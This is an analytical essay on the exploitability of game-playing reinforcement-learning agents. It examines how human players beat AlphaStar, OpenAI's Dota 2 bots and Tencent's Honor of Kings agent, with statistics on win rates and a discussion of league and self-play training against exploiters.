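Here *r* is the player's rating and *r*ᵢ is the opponent's. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. The 568 comes from 400 × √(2 + *u*² + *u*ᵢ²), where *u* and *u*ᵢ are the uncertainties of the two ratings. DeepMind set both to 0.1, the lowest value the system uses. Equal ratings give each player a 50 percent chance of winning. A lead of 100 points raises this to 57 percent, 500 points to 81 percent and 1,000 points to 96 percent.

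DeepMind used the formula in reverse to find the rating that would make an agent's actual results most likely. As a check, it did the same for TLO's last 200 games and got 6,334, compared with the ladder's reported average of 6,336.

A human rated 6,500 is 665 points above the Zerg agent. Since 665 / 568 is about 1.17 and Φ(1.17) is about 0.88, the human should win 88 percent of their games. The same player should win 79 percent of games against the Terran agent and 65 percent against the Protoss agent. A top professional with this rating would beat the Zerg agent five times in a row more than half the time, even without finding any special weakness. *Impressive for RL progress, not for AGI progress* (2019), a critical essay on the forum LessWrong, complains that AlphaStar practically never took a game from the top few players, but its ratings predict roughly that result.

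The ratings are imprecise because each depends heavily on only 30 games. Even if all 30 opponents had been as strong as the agent, the standard error would be about 130 points, so the true rating could easily be 250 points higher or lower. A player in *AlphaStar paper is out*, a thread on Blizzard's forum, lists the second snapshot's ratings as 6,066 for Protoss, 5,621 for Terran and 5,920 for Zerg. By these figures, the Zerg agent's rating fell 85 points over its last 17 days of training, but that could easily be chance.

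Vinyals and colleagues also found that AlphaStar's win rate was close to what the formula gives for the rating gap between it and its opponents. If many weaker players had been using a reliable trick, AlphaStar would have lost to them more often than expected, so this is some evidence that no such trick was common. A rare trick could easily have been missed, because one used by one opponent in 50 would be expected in fewer than two of the 90 games.

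### How AlphaStar lost

Liu describes each of the 90 games in a sentence or two. AlphaStar lost 29 of them, and in 14 of those losses the opponent put up buildings in or near one of its bases early in the game and used them to attack it or stop it expanding. Seven of these games involved photon cannons, Protoss defensive buildings that shoot at nearby enemies. In a cannon rush, a player secretly builds them beside the enemy's base and gradually moves forward. In another four, a Terran player built barracks close to AlphaStar's base so that soldiers would arrive sooner. The remaining three involved bunkers or spine crawlers, which are Terran and Zerg defensive buildings.

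Liu mentions this kind of attack in only four of AlphaStar's wins. The next table separates the games with such an attack from the rest, again giving AlphaStar's wins first.

| Opponent | Early attack with buildings | All other games |
|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters | 0–9 | 23–10 |
| Masters | 4–4 | 34–3 |
| Unranked players | 0–1 | 0–2 |
| **All** | **4–14** | **57–15** |

The difference is large, and the strength of the players who used the method does not fully explain it. Against masters, AlphaStar won 34 of 37 ordinary games but only four of the eight in which its opponents attacked this way. The comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because a short description of a long AlphaStar win may leave out an early attack that failed. The number of games is also small.

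In one cannon rush, AlphaStar's opponent put two pylons, the buildings that power cannons, in a narrow space with a cannon between them. AlphaStar sent workers to destroy them, which is a normal defence, but split the workers between the targets and failed to kill the cannon before it was finished. In another game, AlphaStar's scout saw that a Zerg opponent had not built a second base and that three workers were leaving the first. AlphaStar did not react, and the opponent soon built spine crawlers in AlphaStar's base.

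Poor scouting made these attacks more dangerous. According to Liu, the Zerg agent never sent a worker to look for them and relied on overlords, flying units that are much slower. The Terran agent usually did not scout, but against other Terrans it sent a worker around its base to look for hidden barracks. This was not always enough, as it found the barracks in one of the games it lost.

It is unclear whether these attacks should be called an exploit. Between them, several players of different strengths used the attacks to beat all three agents. But the attacks are standard tricks that also beat humans, and these players did not choose them with AlphaStar in mind. AlphaStar's specific mistakes make it likely that it was unusually vulnerable, but the win rates can't establish this without a comparison to how often the same attacks beat human grandmasters, which Liu does not provide.

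### The warp prism again

Two of the Zerg agent's losses closely resemble MaNa's win in January, when he repeatedly drew AlphaStar's army home with a flying transport. In one, a grandmaster used a warp prism carrying two archons, powerful Protoss fighters, to keep AlphaStar's troops occupied for a long time in the middle of the game. In the other, a master did the same with a warp prism and two immortals, the units MaNa had used. The master had already disrupted AlphaStar's expansion with cannons, so the prism may not have decided the game.

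MaNa had beaten a Protoss prototype that had trained for seven days, whereas the opponents in these two games beat a Zerg agent that had trained for 44 days and played under different limits. So the flaw was probably not unique to the prototype or caused only by its short training. But two games are too few to show how often the final agents made the mistake, and Liu describes the games only briefly, without saying how many times the army turned around.

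In a third loss, a Terran opponent landed troops in several places at once and tied AlphaStar down. The game ended in a base trade, in which each side destroys the other's buildings instead of defending its own. AlphaStar had units worth 135 supply (the game's measure of population) and its opponent had 38, but the opponent destroyed buildings faster and kept some of his own hidden. AlphaStar did not search for them effectively or hide any buildings of its own. Liu concludes that AlphaStar had not learned the rule for winning, but one game is weak evidence for that.

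### Walls, air units and long games

Players who followed the ladder games also thought AlphaStar handled walls, air armies and the late game badly. The 29 losses weakly support each of these claims.

In the clearest example with a wall, a Terran player blocked the way into his base with supply depots. AlphaStar's zerglings, small melee units, ran back and forth in front of the depots instead of breaking through. AlphaStar later had an advantage but did not attack, and it lost. This was a single game against an unranked opponent.

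Air units were important in at least two of AlphaStar's losses. In one, the Zerg agent was close to beating a grandmaster, who then began raiding with battlecruisers, large Terran warships that can teleport across the map. The raids killed many workers and overlords, and by the end AlphaStar was flying unarmed overlords straight at the battlecruisers. In the other, a Protoss player used four tempests, long-range warships, to pick off the Terran agent's army. Battlecruiser raids did not always work. Another opponent lost a battlecruiser while raiding, and AlphaStar won that game.

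In one particularly strange loss, Lurkers, Zerg units that attack from underground, repeatedly drove back the Protoss agent's army for several minutes because AlphaStar had no detector to see them. It had built one earlier in the game, but the opponent killed it and AlphaStar did not replace it. Liu asks whether the agent knew that invisible units require a detector. The earlier detector suggests that the policy had learned something about detection, but not enough to replace a lost detector in this situation.

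The LessWrong essay argues that AlphaStar's Zerg agents settled on early attacks during training, so the Terran and Protoss agents never practised against a good Zerg that played for the late game. If so, the Terran and Protoss agents should have been weaker against human Zergs than against other races, but the final games don't show this. According to Liu's lists, the two agents won 20 of 27 games against Zerg (74 percent) and 23 of 33 against the other races (70 percent). These figures do not adjust for the strength of the opponents, and many of the games ended before the late game, so AlphaStar may still have had the weakness the essay describes.

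The essay's most memorable example is a game in which the Terran agent trapped its own units behind its buildings. It destroyed one building to let them out, then started rebuilding it before they could leave. A commenter on the essay traced the replay to the second snapshot, so the game is not evidence about the final agent. AlphaStar also made this mistake on its own, and it is unclear how an opponent could have caused it deliberately.

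The professionals who worked with DeepMind agreed that weaknesses remained. In DeepMind's announcement of the results, MaNa said "I can still spot some of the system's weaknesses", but he did not name them in the published remark. TLO had noticed that the camera agent missed things when he attacked in several places. According to a viewer of a later interview with TLO and Vinyals, they said that AlphaStar scouted for particular buildings but was worse at scouting than at other parts of the game.

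### Would informed opponents have won more?

AlphaStar was very predictable, but anonymity protected it from players who might have exploited this. Liu found that the Protoss agent opened almost every game by raiding with adepts, fast ground units that kill workers, and then with oracles. In 28 of its 30 games, the Zerg agent built a second base and then ravagers, ground units with a long-range attack. Liu contrasts this repetition with a professional final where one player used six different tactics in six games. *TStarBot-X* (2020), a paper on a later StarCraft agent, reports that AlphaStar's Zerg built only four types of fighting unit in all of its games against other Zergs.

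According to the LessWrong essay, a player who expected the Zerg agent's early attacks could easily defend against them. If so, players who knew they were facing AlphaStar should have beaten it more often. Someone in the Blizzard forum thread predicted that its ratings would fall quickly once players knew they were facing it. Dave Churchill, an AI researcher at Memorial University of Newfoundland, told Scientific American that AlphaStar was still vulnerable to strategies it had not seen before.

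These were predictions, and the ladder test provides very little evidence for or against them. The second snapshot played about ten more games per race after its anonymity was compromised, and its ratings were still rising when DeepMind stopped. But the matchmaking system chose its opponents, many of whom may not have recognised the accounts or studied the replays.

Games at BlizzCon, Blizzard's annual convention, provide slightly better evidence. People there played a newer version of AlphaStar and knew they were playing it. Commenters on the LessWrong essay report that it beat Serral, the 2018 world champion, four games to one. In the game it lost, it kept making the same Terran units while Serral's late-game army destroyed them. A streamer at the same event won seven of his ten games. One commenter thought the streamer had largely figured AlphaStar out by the end, and predicted that he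 would win over 90 percent of games if he could play another 100.

The 7–3 score is an observed result, but a player with an even chance in each game would win at least seven of ten about one time in six. The 90 percent figure is a guess about what more practice would achieve. It may well be right because, unlike ladder players, the streamer knew who his opponent was and could play it again.

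## OpenAI Five's open weekend against the public

For one long weekend in April 2019, anyone could play OpenAI Five, knowing what it was, and come back to try again. AlphaStar's opponents on the ladder didn't know they were playing it and couldn't choose to face it again, so the weekend is much better evidence of what happens when people deliberately look for weaknesses in one of these agents. OpenAI Five lost only 42 of its 7,257 games, but one team beat it ten times in a row.

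### The one-on-one bot of 2017

The public had already beaten one of OpenAI's earlier bots. In 2017 OpenAI built a program for one-on-one Dota 2, in which each side controls a single hero and wins by killing the other hero twice or destroying a tower. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) reports that the bot beat Arteezy, one of the world's best players, 10–0 and the former world champion Dendi 2–0 that August, in the week of The International. Sumail, the top one-on-one player, lost 6–0 and called the bot unbeatable.

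OpenAI also let visitors to the event try to beat the bot in any way they liked. The visitors played more than 1,000 games and found three methods that worked.

The strangest tactic was creep pulling. A player walked past the bot's outer towers to where its creeps appeared and got them to chase him. He repeated this with each new wave until he was leading dozens of creeps around the map. With no creeps to help defend it, the bot's tower eventually fell.

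The second method was to buy two cheap items, an orb of venom and a wind lace, which made the player much faster than the bot at the start of the game. This allowed a quick first kill, and the player then had to use the lead to get a second. The third was to hit the bot with three to five razes, a damaging spell, within a few seconds at the very start. OpenAI says this took a lot of skill, and that several players rated between 6,000 and 7,000 managed it. (Dota 2 has its own MMR scale, unrelated to StarCraft's. In 2017, 58 percent of players were below 3,000.)

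Creep pulling is the clearest exploit of the three. It required little of the skill that Arteezy and Sumail had, and it worked because the bot had no good response to an unusual tactic. The razes are closer to ordinary good play.

OpenAI explained that the bot became confused in situations very different from those it had met in training. It had learned by playing against itself, and its copies presumably rarely walked away with a crowd of creeps following them. In a simpler example, the professional player Pajkatt bought a magic wand, an item that stores healing, unusually early. He then lured the bot into a fight and healed himself during it. The bot was normally very good at judging who would win a fight, but it had never faced an opponent with an early wand.

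OpenAI added the wand to the items used in training. Three days later Sumail noticed that the bot had learned to cast razes from where he couldn't see it, which stops a wand from gaining charges. Changing the training had easily fixed a known weakness, and OpenAI expected the same approach to work against the three methods the public had used. It did not think this would be enough for the five-on-five game, where an agent would have to handle strange situations that nobody had listed in advance.

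The amateurs' success and the professionals' failure are not perfectly comparable. Alex Irpan, a machine-learning researcher, notes on his blog that the public played an older version of the bot. Small differences between versions mattered. One version beat Sumail 6–0, but he won two games out of three against the version from the day before. Odd tactics did not always work. One player tried to distract the bot with his courier and lost.

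### The Arena

At the end of the OG match on 13 April, OpenAI announced that it would open the system to the public in an event called OpenAI Five Arena. OpenAI said it wanted to find out "to what extent OpenAI Five is exploitable or can otherwise be reliably beaten". It wrote that it had known clever strategies would beat the one-on-one bot, but did not know how far the same was true of OpenAI Five.

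The Arena opened on the evening of Thursday 18 April and closed just before midnight on Sunday 21 April, 78 hours later. Players could compete as a team against OpenAI Five or play alongside it in a separate cooperative mode. Competitive games used much the same rules as the OG match, with the same 17 heroes and, according to Player.One, no bans during the draft.

Everyone played the same fixed version of OpenAI Five. An OpenAI team member, nadipity, who hosted a Reddit Q&A thread that weekend, relayed a colleague's explanation that the team had exported the model a few days earlier and would not update it from Arena games. The human players, however, could learn from each game and from one another. ONE Esports reports that they discussed the system's apparent weaknesses in Reddit threads and on Discord servers set up for the purpose.

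Many people expected the public to succeed. Irpan predicted that somebody would find a simple trick the system handled badly, because the number of people trying would matter more than how good they were. In an interview after OG's defeat, team member Johan "N0tail" Sundstein said he thought OG would win at least one game if it played five more, and would win "very very reliably" if it could play 50. He believed the system had exploitable flaws in how it dealt with vision (which parts of the map each team can see).

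### What the 99.4 percent counts

Berner and colleagues report that OpenAI Five played 3,193 teams and won 7,215 of the 7,257 games, or 99.4 percent. Twenty-nine teams won the other 42 games.

The wins include 3,140 games that the human team abandoned. People often quit when they were losing, and some left straight after the draft because their line-ups looked bad. In the games abandoned after the draft, OpenAI's drafting program, the only part of the system that looked ahead, had in effect won before play began. A small number of teams probably left for technical or personal reasons. Excluding all abandoned games, OpenAI Five won 4,075 of 4,117, or 99.0 percent, and its loss rate rises from 0.58 to 1.02 percent.

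Both percentages are shares of games, although people have often read them as shares of players. GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* makes this mistake in its title, and Berner and colleagues make it once in their paper. The share of teams happens to be similar. If 29 teams won at least once, 99.1 percent of teams never won.

Most of those teams played only a few games. The average was 2.3, and OpenAI Five lost only around 1 percent of its games, so a typical team would not be expected to win any. The teams that did win played more. GamesBeat gives their combined win rate as 24 percent, so their 42 wins must have taken about 175 games, or six to eight per team, depending on how many winning teams there were. This doesn't prove that practice helped, because playing more games also gives a team more chances of a lucky win. But OpenAI Five's 99.4 percent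 win rate mostly reflects games against teams facing it for the first or second time.

The winners were also very good players. According to GamesBeat, the 115 players on winning sides had an average rating of 6,500. OpenAI had put a rating of 5,000 at about the 95th percentile of Dota 2 players.

The first human win came in the 459th game, more than six hours after the Arena opened. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* reports that only three teams had won after 1,000 games. These results are weak evidence that people needed time to learn how to win. If the chance of a human win had been the same all weekend, there would have been about a 7 percent chance of no human wins in the first 458 games, and about six wins would have been expected in the first 1,000.

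### How many teams won?

Published counts of the teams that beat OpenAI Five differ. Berner and colleagues report 29. Player.One and another news report, *Feeble humans prove no match for OpenAI’s Dota 2 gods*, say 22. WIN.gg says 42, apparently because it counted each of OpenAI Five's losses as a loss to a different team.

The winning streaks provide a check on these numbers. GamesBeat lists one team that won ten games, three that won three in a row and four that won two in a row. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) gives the same figures for the ten-win and three-win teams. Together these eight teams won at least 27 games, which leaves at most 15 for everyone else. Even if a different team won each of those 15, only 23 teams won a game.

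So 29 cannot be right if the streaks are right and everyone counted teams the same way. Twenty-two would fit if, for example, one of the eight teams won an extra game outside its streak. The 115 winning players fit too, because 23 teams of five have 115 members, while 29 separate teams would have 145.

Berner and colleagues may have counted differently, treating each set of five players as a separate team. A group that replaced one member between wins would then count as two teams. With no shared players, 3,193 teams of five would need 15,965 players, but WIN.gg reports only 15,019 in the competitive mode, which suggests that some players moved between teams. Neither count comes with a definition of a team, so this explanation is a guess. It is safest to say that between 22 and 29 teams won, or 0.7 to 0.9 percent of those that played.

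WIN.gg also says only two teams had winning streaks of three or more, while GamesBeat and Engadget say four teams did. All three agree that one team won ten in a row.

### Alpha Red and the other winners

According to ONE Esports, the first team to win was Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand, which got 34 kills to OpenAI Five's 24 in a 45-minute game. ONE Esports also mentions allegations of cheating on the human side in connection with this win, but gives no details and does not say who made them. It does not repeat the allegations when it describes the team that won ten games. Even without Alpha Red's win, OpenAI Five would have lost 41 games, so the case that people could beat it repeatedly does not depend on that win.

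The human wins were slow. According to Player.One, the shortest took 26 minutes and 32 seconds and the longest took an hour and 11 minutes. OpenAI Five had won its second game against OG in less than 21 minutes, so the winning teams had at least survived the period in which it often finished off its opponents. Player.One also lists a game in which OpenAI Five got 68 kills. The context suggests that this was one of its 42 losses, in which case the system won many fights but still lost its base.

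Human teams won 27 games from the Radiant corner of the map and 15 from the Dire corner. The map may partly explain the difference. In the Reddit thread, an OpenAI team member said Radiant won 55 to 56 percent of the system's games against itself when the line-ups were random and the same for both sides.

### How one team won ten in a row

According to Player.One, a player called "ainodehna" led the ten-win team. ONE Esports briefly describes the team's tactics, which were consistent from game to game.

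The human players' main tactic was split-pushing, which means attacking several lanes while avoiding team fights. OpenAI Five was most dangerous when it gathered its heroes and marched down one lane with its creeps. But if all five bots went to one lane, nobody was left to stop a human player from attacking a tower in another.

Split-pushing is risky because the grouped enemy may destroy the undefended base first. The team countered this by cutting creeps, which means killing them before they got near the base. Dota 2's backdoor protection rule makes buildings much harder to destroy when the attackers have no creeps nearby, so OpenAI Five could arrive with all its heroes and still fail to break in.

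The team also used invisibility, which OpenAI Five handled badly. A player could disappear and escape when the bots tried to gang up on him, or attack a building and leave before they responded. Finally, the players bought items that do extra damage to buildings. Once they had exposed the ancient, the building a team must destroy to win, OpenAI Five was slow to defend it, and the players destroyed it quickly.

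ONE Esports does not say which heroes the team picked. The pool included Riki, whom Topson had played for OG and who can turn invisible, but other heroes can also do this with the right item. In a forum thread that gwern started on the day of the OG match, one commenter called split-pushing the typical answer to an early grouped attack. The commenter said that the heroes who make it possible were not among the 17, but the ten-win team evidently managed with those available.

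### Which parts of OpenAI Five failed?

At least one weakness that players found was outside the learned policy. To see an invisible hero, a team needs special items such as sentry wards, and nadipity explained that hand-written rules decided when OpenAI Five bought wards. The rules could also affect how it used them. The bots sometimes placed several wards on the same spot, and OpenAI's team suspected that this was only to make room for higher-priority items. A colleague in the same thread listed warding among the things that had been unexpectedly hard for the system to learn. N0tail's complaint about vision was probably about the same problem.

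Greg Brockman of OpenAI drew a similar distinction in a tweet that ONE Esports quotes. He called the scripted components "a clear weakness that won't change with training", and gave invisibility as an example of something the system could still learn. If he was right, more training would have helped against players who hid, but it might not have fully solved the problem while a script still bought the system's items.

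Other weaknesses came from missing information. One player in the Reddit thread pointed out that the bots could not see where an enemy had placed Shrapnel, a spell that damages everyone in an area. They walked into it and left only after taking damage. An OpenAI team member agreed and said that the engineers had left some of the available game information out of the bots' inputs.

Jonathan Raiman, the OpenAI researcher, said the network could receive data on only a certain number of units at once, and that when the map was crowded it received data on those closest to its heroes. This may be relevant to split-pushing, because if the bots had gathered in one lane, the units left out would be the distant ones, where a split-pushing team does its damage. Raiman did not connect the limit with any particular loss.

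The slow defence of the ancient is harder to blame on scripts or inputs, because OpenAI Five controlled its heroes' movements and always received the state of its base as input. The delay looks like an error in the policy. OpenAI Five trained against copies of itself, which tended to fight as a group, so it may seldom have had to leave a fight to save its base from one or two players.

### Could it have been luck?

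Suppose every team had the same chance of winning each game, equal to the average of 42 in 7,257. A team's chance of winning ten particular games in a row would then be

(42 / 7,257)¹⁰ ≈ 4 × 10⁻²³

or about 4 in 10²³. No number of extra teams or games would make that believable. Of course, the teams were not all equally good, so the more useful question is how good a team would have to be before ten straight wins became plausible.

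| Chance of winning each game | Chance of winning ten in a row |
|---|---|
| 0.58% (all Arena games) | 4 in 10²³ |
| 1.02% (without abandoned games) | 1 in 10²⁰ |
| 19% (the other winning teams) | 1 in 13 million |
| 50% | 1 in 1,024 |
| 75% | 1 in 18 |
| 90% | 1 in 3 |

The 19 percent comes from GamesBeat's figures. If the ten-win team played only those ten games, the other winners won 32 of about 165.

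A team with even odds would win its next ten games only once in 1,024 tries. This slightly overstates the case, because ainodehna's team was singled out for having the longest streak, and another team could have had it instead. But if all 29 winning teams had even odds and played ten games each, the chance that at least one would win all ten is still only about 3 percent. A single team with even odds that played 50 games would have about a 2 percent chance of winning ten in a row at some point. So ainodehna's team was very probably a clear favourite against OpenAI Five, and may well have been winning at least three games in four.

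The shorter streaks don't need a special explanation. If 21 other teams each played eight games with a 19 percent chance of winning each one, we would expect four or five of them to win at least two in a row. GamesBeat reports that seven did, but some of these teams were surely better than others, which could easily account for the difference.

### Skill or an exploit?

Between October 2018 and the Arena, OpenAI Five beat four professional teams, including the reigning world champions, without losing a game. During the Arena, a team of public players beat it ten times in a row. Either this team was far better at Dota 2 than the world champions, or it had found a way of playing that worked especially well against OpenAI Five.

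The second explanation is much more likely, given how the team won. The players avoided fighting OpenAI Five, which a better team would not have needed to do. Their method also depended on errors that strong human players would be unlikely to repeat for ten games. Split-pushing works against humans too, but a professional team that lost its ancient to a couple of invisible players would keep someone back to defend it in the next game.

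However, the method was not easy to use. OG had already tried invisibility and creep cutting, and lost. It kept ending up in group fights, which the ten-win team avoided, so these tactics may only work alongside split-pushing. The full plan requires five players who can coordinate across the map and escape opponents that react very quickly.

Weaker teams do not seem to have learned to use ainodehna's method reliably, since no other team won more than three games in a row. WIN.gg reported that teams repeated their most successful patterns because they knew the bots would not change, but it did not say that anyone borrowed ainodehna's. Brockman told GamesBeat that the community had catalogued every weakness, and that no one had found the kind of "easy-to-execute exploits" that affect hand-programmed bots. OpenAI had an interest in saying so, but the results are consistent with his claim. In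 2017, by contrast, visitors to The International found three ways to beat the one-on-one bot in about 1,000 games, and at least one of them did not require great skill.

The lack of imitators would be stronger evidence if the Arena had lasted longer. A team that heard about the method on Sunday afternoon had only a few hours to find five good players, learn the plan and play some games. The best professional teams also had little reason to prepare. A commenter in gwern's thread had predicted that they would not practise a 17-hero version of the game without a large prize, since they had paid tournaments to train for. So we don't know how often a team like OG would have won after a week of split-pushing practice. N0tail guessed that 50 games would be enough to win reliably, and the ten-win streak makes that more believable.

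OpenAI closed the Arena on schedule. It kept no public version running because each update to Dota 2 would have required more training, so nobody could investigate further by playing against it. The ten wins probably came from a very good team finding an exploit that only very good teams could use. Thousands of teams had looked for an exploit, but only one is known to have found a method that won consistently.

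### A larger test in Honor of Kings

A year later, Tencent ran a much larger public test of a similar agent. The agent played Honor of Kings, a mobile game that, like Dota 2, has two teams of five heroes, three lanes and a base to destroy. *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ye et al., 2020) describes the agent, which could play 40 heroes. It used search to choose its heroes in the draft, but during the game it acted from a learned policy alone, as OpenAI Five did.

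For five days in May 2020, highly ranked players could challenge the agent repeatedly from inside the official game. Those who won received an honorary title and in-game rewards. The agent won 627,280 of 642,047 games, or 97.7 percent.

This is lower than OpenAI Five's 99.4 percent, but Tencent's agent was not necessarily more exploitable. Tencent admitted only strong players, who would probably win more often than the general public that OpenAI let play. Tencent's agent also had to handle more than twice as many heroes.

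The Honor of Kings test had almost 90 times as many games as the Arena, all against good players with a reason to look for weaknesses, so in that respect it is stronger evidence. If an easy, reliable trick had become widely known in the first day or two, the win rate should have fallen well below 97.7 percent.

An average can't show whether a few people had found their own way to beat the agent. Its 14,767 losses might have been spread over a huge number of players, or a small group might have won repeatedly. A player with a 2.3 percent chance of winning each game wins three in a row about once in 82,000 tries. In a test this large, several such streaks could occur by luck, so they would not settle the question. A streak of ten would be as hard to explain by luck as it was in the Arena.

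## How the two projects trained against exploitation

DeepMind and OpenAI both looked for their agents' weaknesses during training. DeepMind trained extra agents solely to beat AlphaStar or its training partners. OpenAI trained OpenAI Five against its own past versions and randomised the conditions of its games. There is good evidence that such methods make an agent harder for other programs to beat, but much less evidence that they make it harder for people to exploit.

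### Why self-play can go in circles

In plain self-play, an agent trains only against its current version. It learns to beat itself, but that doesn't necessarily make it harder for other opponents to beat.

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors agent starts by always playing rock, and each new version is the best response to the one before. The second version always plays paper, the third scissors, and the fourth rock again. The agent never becomes harder to exploit, although training seems to be going well because each version beats its predecessor in every game. Any version still loses every game to an opponent who plays the move that beats it.

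An agent may keep getting better at beating its current self while losing the ability to beat an earlier version, which DeepMind calls forgetting.

StarCraft adds another problem because its strategies take a long time to learn. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of an agent that already fights well with ground units. If it tries building flying units, it will use them badly at first and lose more games, so training pushes it back to ground units. The same happens to its copies, so none of them gets to practise against a good air army.

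One remedy is fictitious self-play, in which the agent trains against all its previous versions, chosen with equal probability. A rock-paper-scissors agent that has learned to play paper still faces its old rock-playing versions, which would beat it if it switched straight to scissors. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the mixture of all the versions gradually approaches perfect play. The latest version alone is not guaranteed to do so, and could still always play paper.

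DeepMind found that fictitious self-play was not enough to produce strong StarCraft agents. An agent played many of its games against old versions of itself that it beat almost every time, and it learned little from those games.

### How AlphaStar's league worked

AlphaStar's training system drew difficult opponents more often. If *x* is the agent's chance of beating an opponent, the system gave that opponent a weight of

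f(*x*) = (1 − *x*)^*p*

and drew opponents in proportion to their weights. A higher *p* concentrates more of the games on the hardest opponents. The table works this out for three opponents with *p* = 2. The last column uses a second weighting, *x*(1 − *x*), which favours opponents near the agent's own level.

| Agent's chance of winning | (1 − *x*)² | Share of games | Share with *x*(1 − *x*) |
|---|---|---|---|
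| 90% | 0.01 | 1% | 18% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 28% | 50% |
| 20% | 0.64 | 71% | 32% |

The first weighting is especially useful against exploits because it gives the agent more practice against players that beat it. Suppose a league has 100 players, and the agent wins 90 percent of its games against 99 of them but only 20 percent against the last. It would meet that last player in 39 games out of 100 with *p* = 2, compared with one in 100 if all players were equally likely to be chosen.

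Training against the league only helps if an agent in it has found the exploit. DeepMind therefore trained 12 agents at once. Each of the three races had one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters. DeepMind periodically added a frozen copy of each agent to the league, which had almost 900 players by the end of the 44 days of training.

| | Main agents | Main exploiters | League exploiters |
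|---|---|---|---|
| **Opponents** | 35% current main agents; 50% all past players; 15% past main agents they can no longer beat and past main exploiters | Main agents | All past players |
| **When they add a copy** | Every 2 billion steps | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | After beating every player in the league in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps |
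| **Reset to imitating humans** | Never | After every copy | After a quarter of copies |

The main agents were the ones DeepMind wanted to play against people. A main exploiter looked for flaws in the current main agents, while a league exploiter looked for strategies that no agent in the league could beat. An exploiter could use a strategy that would lose to most players, as long as it exposed a flaw in its target.

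The resets encouraged exploiters to find new strategies instead of refining old ones. They also limited training time. At about 50,000 steps a second, a main exploiter had at most 22 hours before it had to start again. An exploiter that was losing more than four games in five to the current main agent could practise against that agent's older copies, using the second weighting.

AlphaStar's training used human games to keep a range of strategies in the league. Every agent started by imitating 971,000 replays from players rated above 3,500, and training penalised it for moving too far from that imitation. In some games, a main agent also received a summary of the strategy in a human replay, including the first 20 units and buildings, and earned a reward for following it. This kept it practising strategies that it might otherwise have abandoned.

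### What the exploiters added

DeepMind tested these ideas by adding or removing one at a time. To save computing power, it used one map, only Protoss agents and 10 billion training steps, about a twentieth of what each main agent received in the full league. It then rated the results with Elo, which estimates strength from wins and losses. Each rating came from 11,000 games against a fixed set of test agents.

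The first comparison used only main agents and varied their opponents. The last column gives the agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

| Training opponents | Elo | Lowest win rate against a past version |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, hardest most often | 1,273 | 70% |
| Current version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half current version, half hardest past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

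The agent trained only against itself had almost the same Elo rating as the best agent, but it lost most of its games against at least one of its own past versions, a weakness that Elo alone would not have revealed. Training only against past versions produced an agent that forgot much less but was also much weaker.

The second comparison started from the best of these methods and added exploiters.

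| League | Elo of the main agents | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With league exploiters too | 1,824 | 62% |

Relative population performance is the expected result when two leagues play each other, each using the mixture of its agents that does best against the other. The rise from 6 to 62 percent and the gain of 284 Elo points are both large. The Elo gain corresponds to winning between two thirds and three quarters of games.

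The gain in Elo is better evidence than the population measure about the agents that people played. A league can score well on the population measure by mixing many different agents, but AlphaStar used one policy per race on the public ladder.

Human data made an even bigger difference than exploiters. Without it, AlphaStar's Elo was 149. Imitating human games alone gave 936, and reinforcement learning that started from imitation gave 1,020. Adding a penalty for moving away from human play raised the rating to 1,400, and adding the strategy summaries as well raised it to 1,540.

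Letting the agent act faster made it weaker. Doubling the limit on its actions lowered its rating from 1,540 to 1,411, and removing the limit lowered it to 1,392. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that the faster agents spent their training on precise control instead of learning different strategies. This fits MaNa's complaint about the December agents, which had looser limits and built little besides basic units.

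### Held-out strategies and three million cycles

DeepMind also tested the full league against 17 strategies kept out of training. It chose the strategies by hand, including a cannon rush and early flying units, and trained a separate agent to play each one. As training went on, the main agents won more than 80 of 160 games against a growing share of these opponents.

This was a better test than games against the agents' own training partners, but it did not predict how AlphaStar would do against cannon rushes on the ladder. Cannons featured in seven of its final 29 losses there. The main agents may have failed against the cannon rusher while beating most of the other opponents, or they may have beaten it only slightly more than half the time. The cannon rusher may also have been much worse at cannon rushes than a human.

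A later experiment at Tencent makes the last explanation plausible. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, tried to teach agents six unusual build orders using AlphaStar's reward for following a human strategy. None learned to complete its build order. They tended to earn reward by building the common units and to leave out the important ones. However, Huang and colleagues chose build orders that their main agent already executed badly, and trained on them for only a tenth as many steps as an AlphaStar main exploiter could train for.

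Vinyals and colleagues also looked for rock-paper-scissors cycles in the league, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each at least 70 percent of the time. They found around 3,000,000 cycles that involved at least one exploiter, and around 200 among main agents alone. Main agents were probably about a third of the league, so if cycles had been as common among them as in the rest of the league, they would have had roughly 100,000.

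Newer main agents consistently beat older ones, as DeepMind had designed the league to achieve, so they were clearly not cycling through the same strategies. But this result covers only players in the league, so a strategy from outside it could still beat every main agent.

The exploiters became less successful over time. Vinyals and colleagues take this as a sign that the main agents were becoming more robust. Huang and colleagues saw the same decline in their smaller copy of AlphaStar but concluded that the exploiters were getting worse at finding weaknesses. A newly reset exploiter gets very few wins to learn from against a strong main agent, so it may fail even when a flaw exists.

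The second explanation is partly right, at least for the copy. Huang and colleagues trained it for ten days and then tested it against every agent from its own league and from their improved league. It won 70 percent of its games on average, but only 1 percent against its toughest opponent. It still had weaknesses that better exploiters could find. DeepMind's original had about 20 times as much training, so it may have had fewer weaknesses.

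### How OpenAI Five chose its opponents

OpenAI Five learned without human games or exploiters. It played 80 percent of its training games against its latest version and 20 percent against past versions. OpenAI included the past versions to avoid what it calls strategy collapse, in which an agent needs only a few strategies to beat its latest predecessor and forgets how to play against anything else.

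Berner and colleagues describe how the system chose among the past versions. Each version *i* had a score *q*ᵢ, and the chance *p*ᵢ of drawing it was proportional to e^*q*ᵢ. Every ten iterations of training, the system added the current agent to the pool with a score equal to the highest already there. When the current agent beat a past version, that version's score fell:

*q*ᵢ ← *q*ᵢ − 0.01 / (*N* *p*ᵢ)

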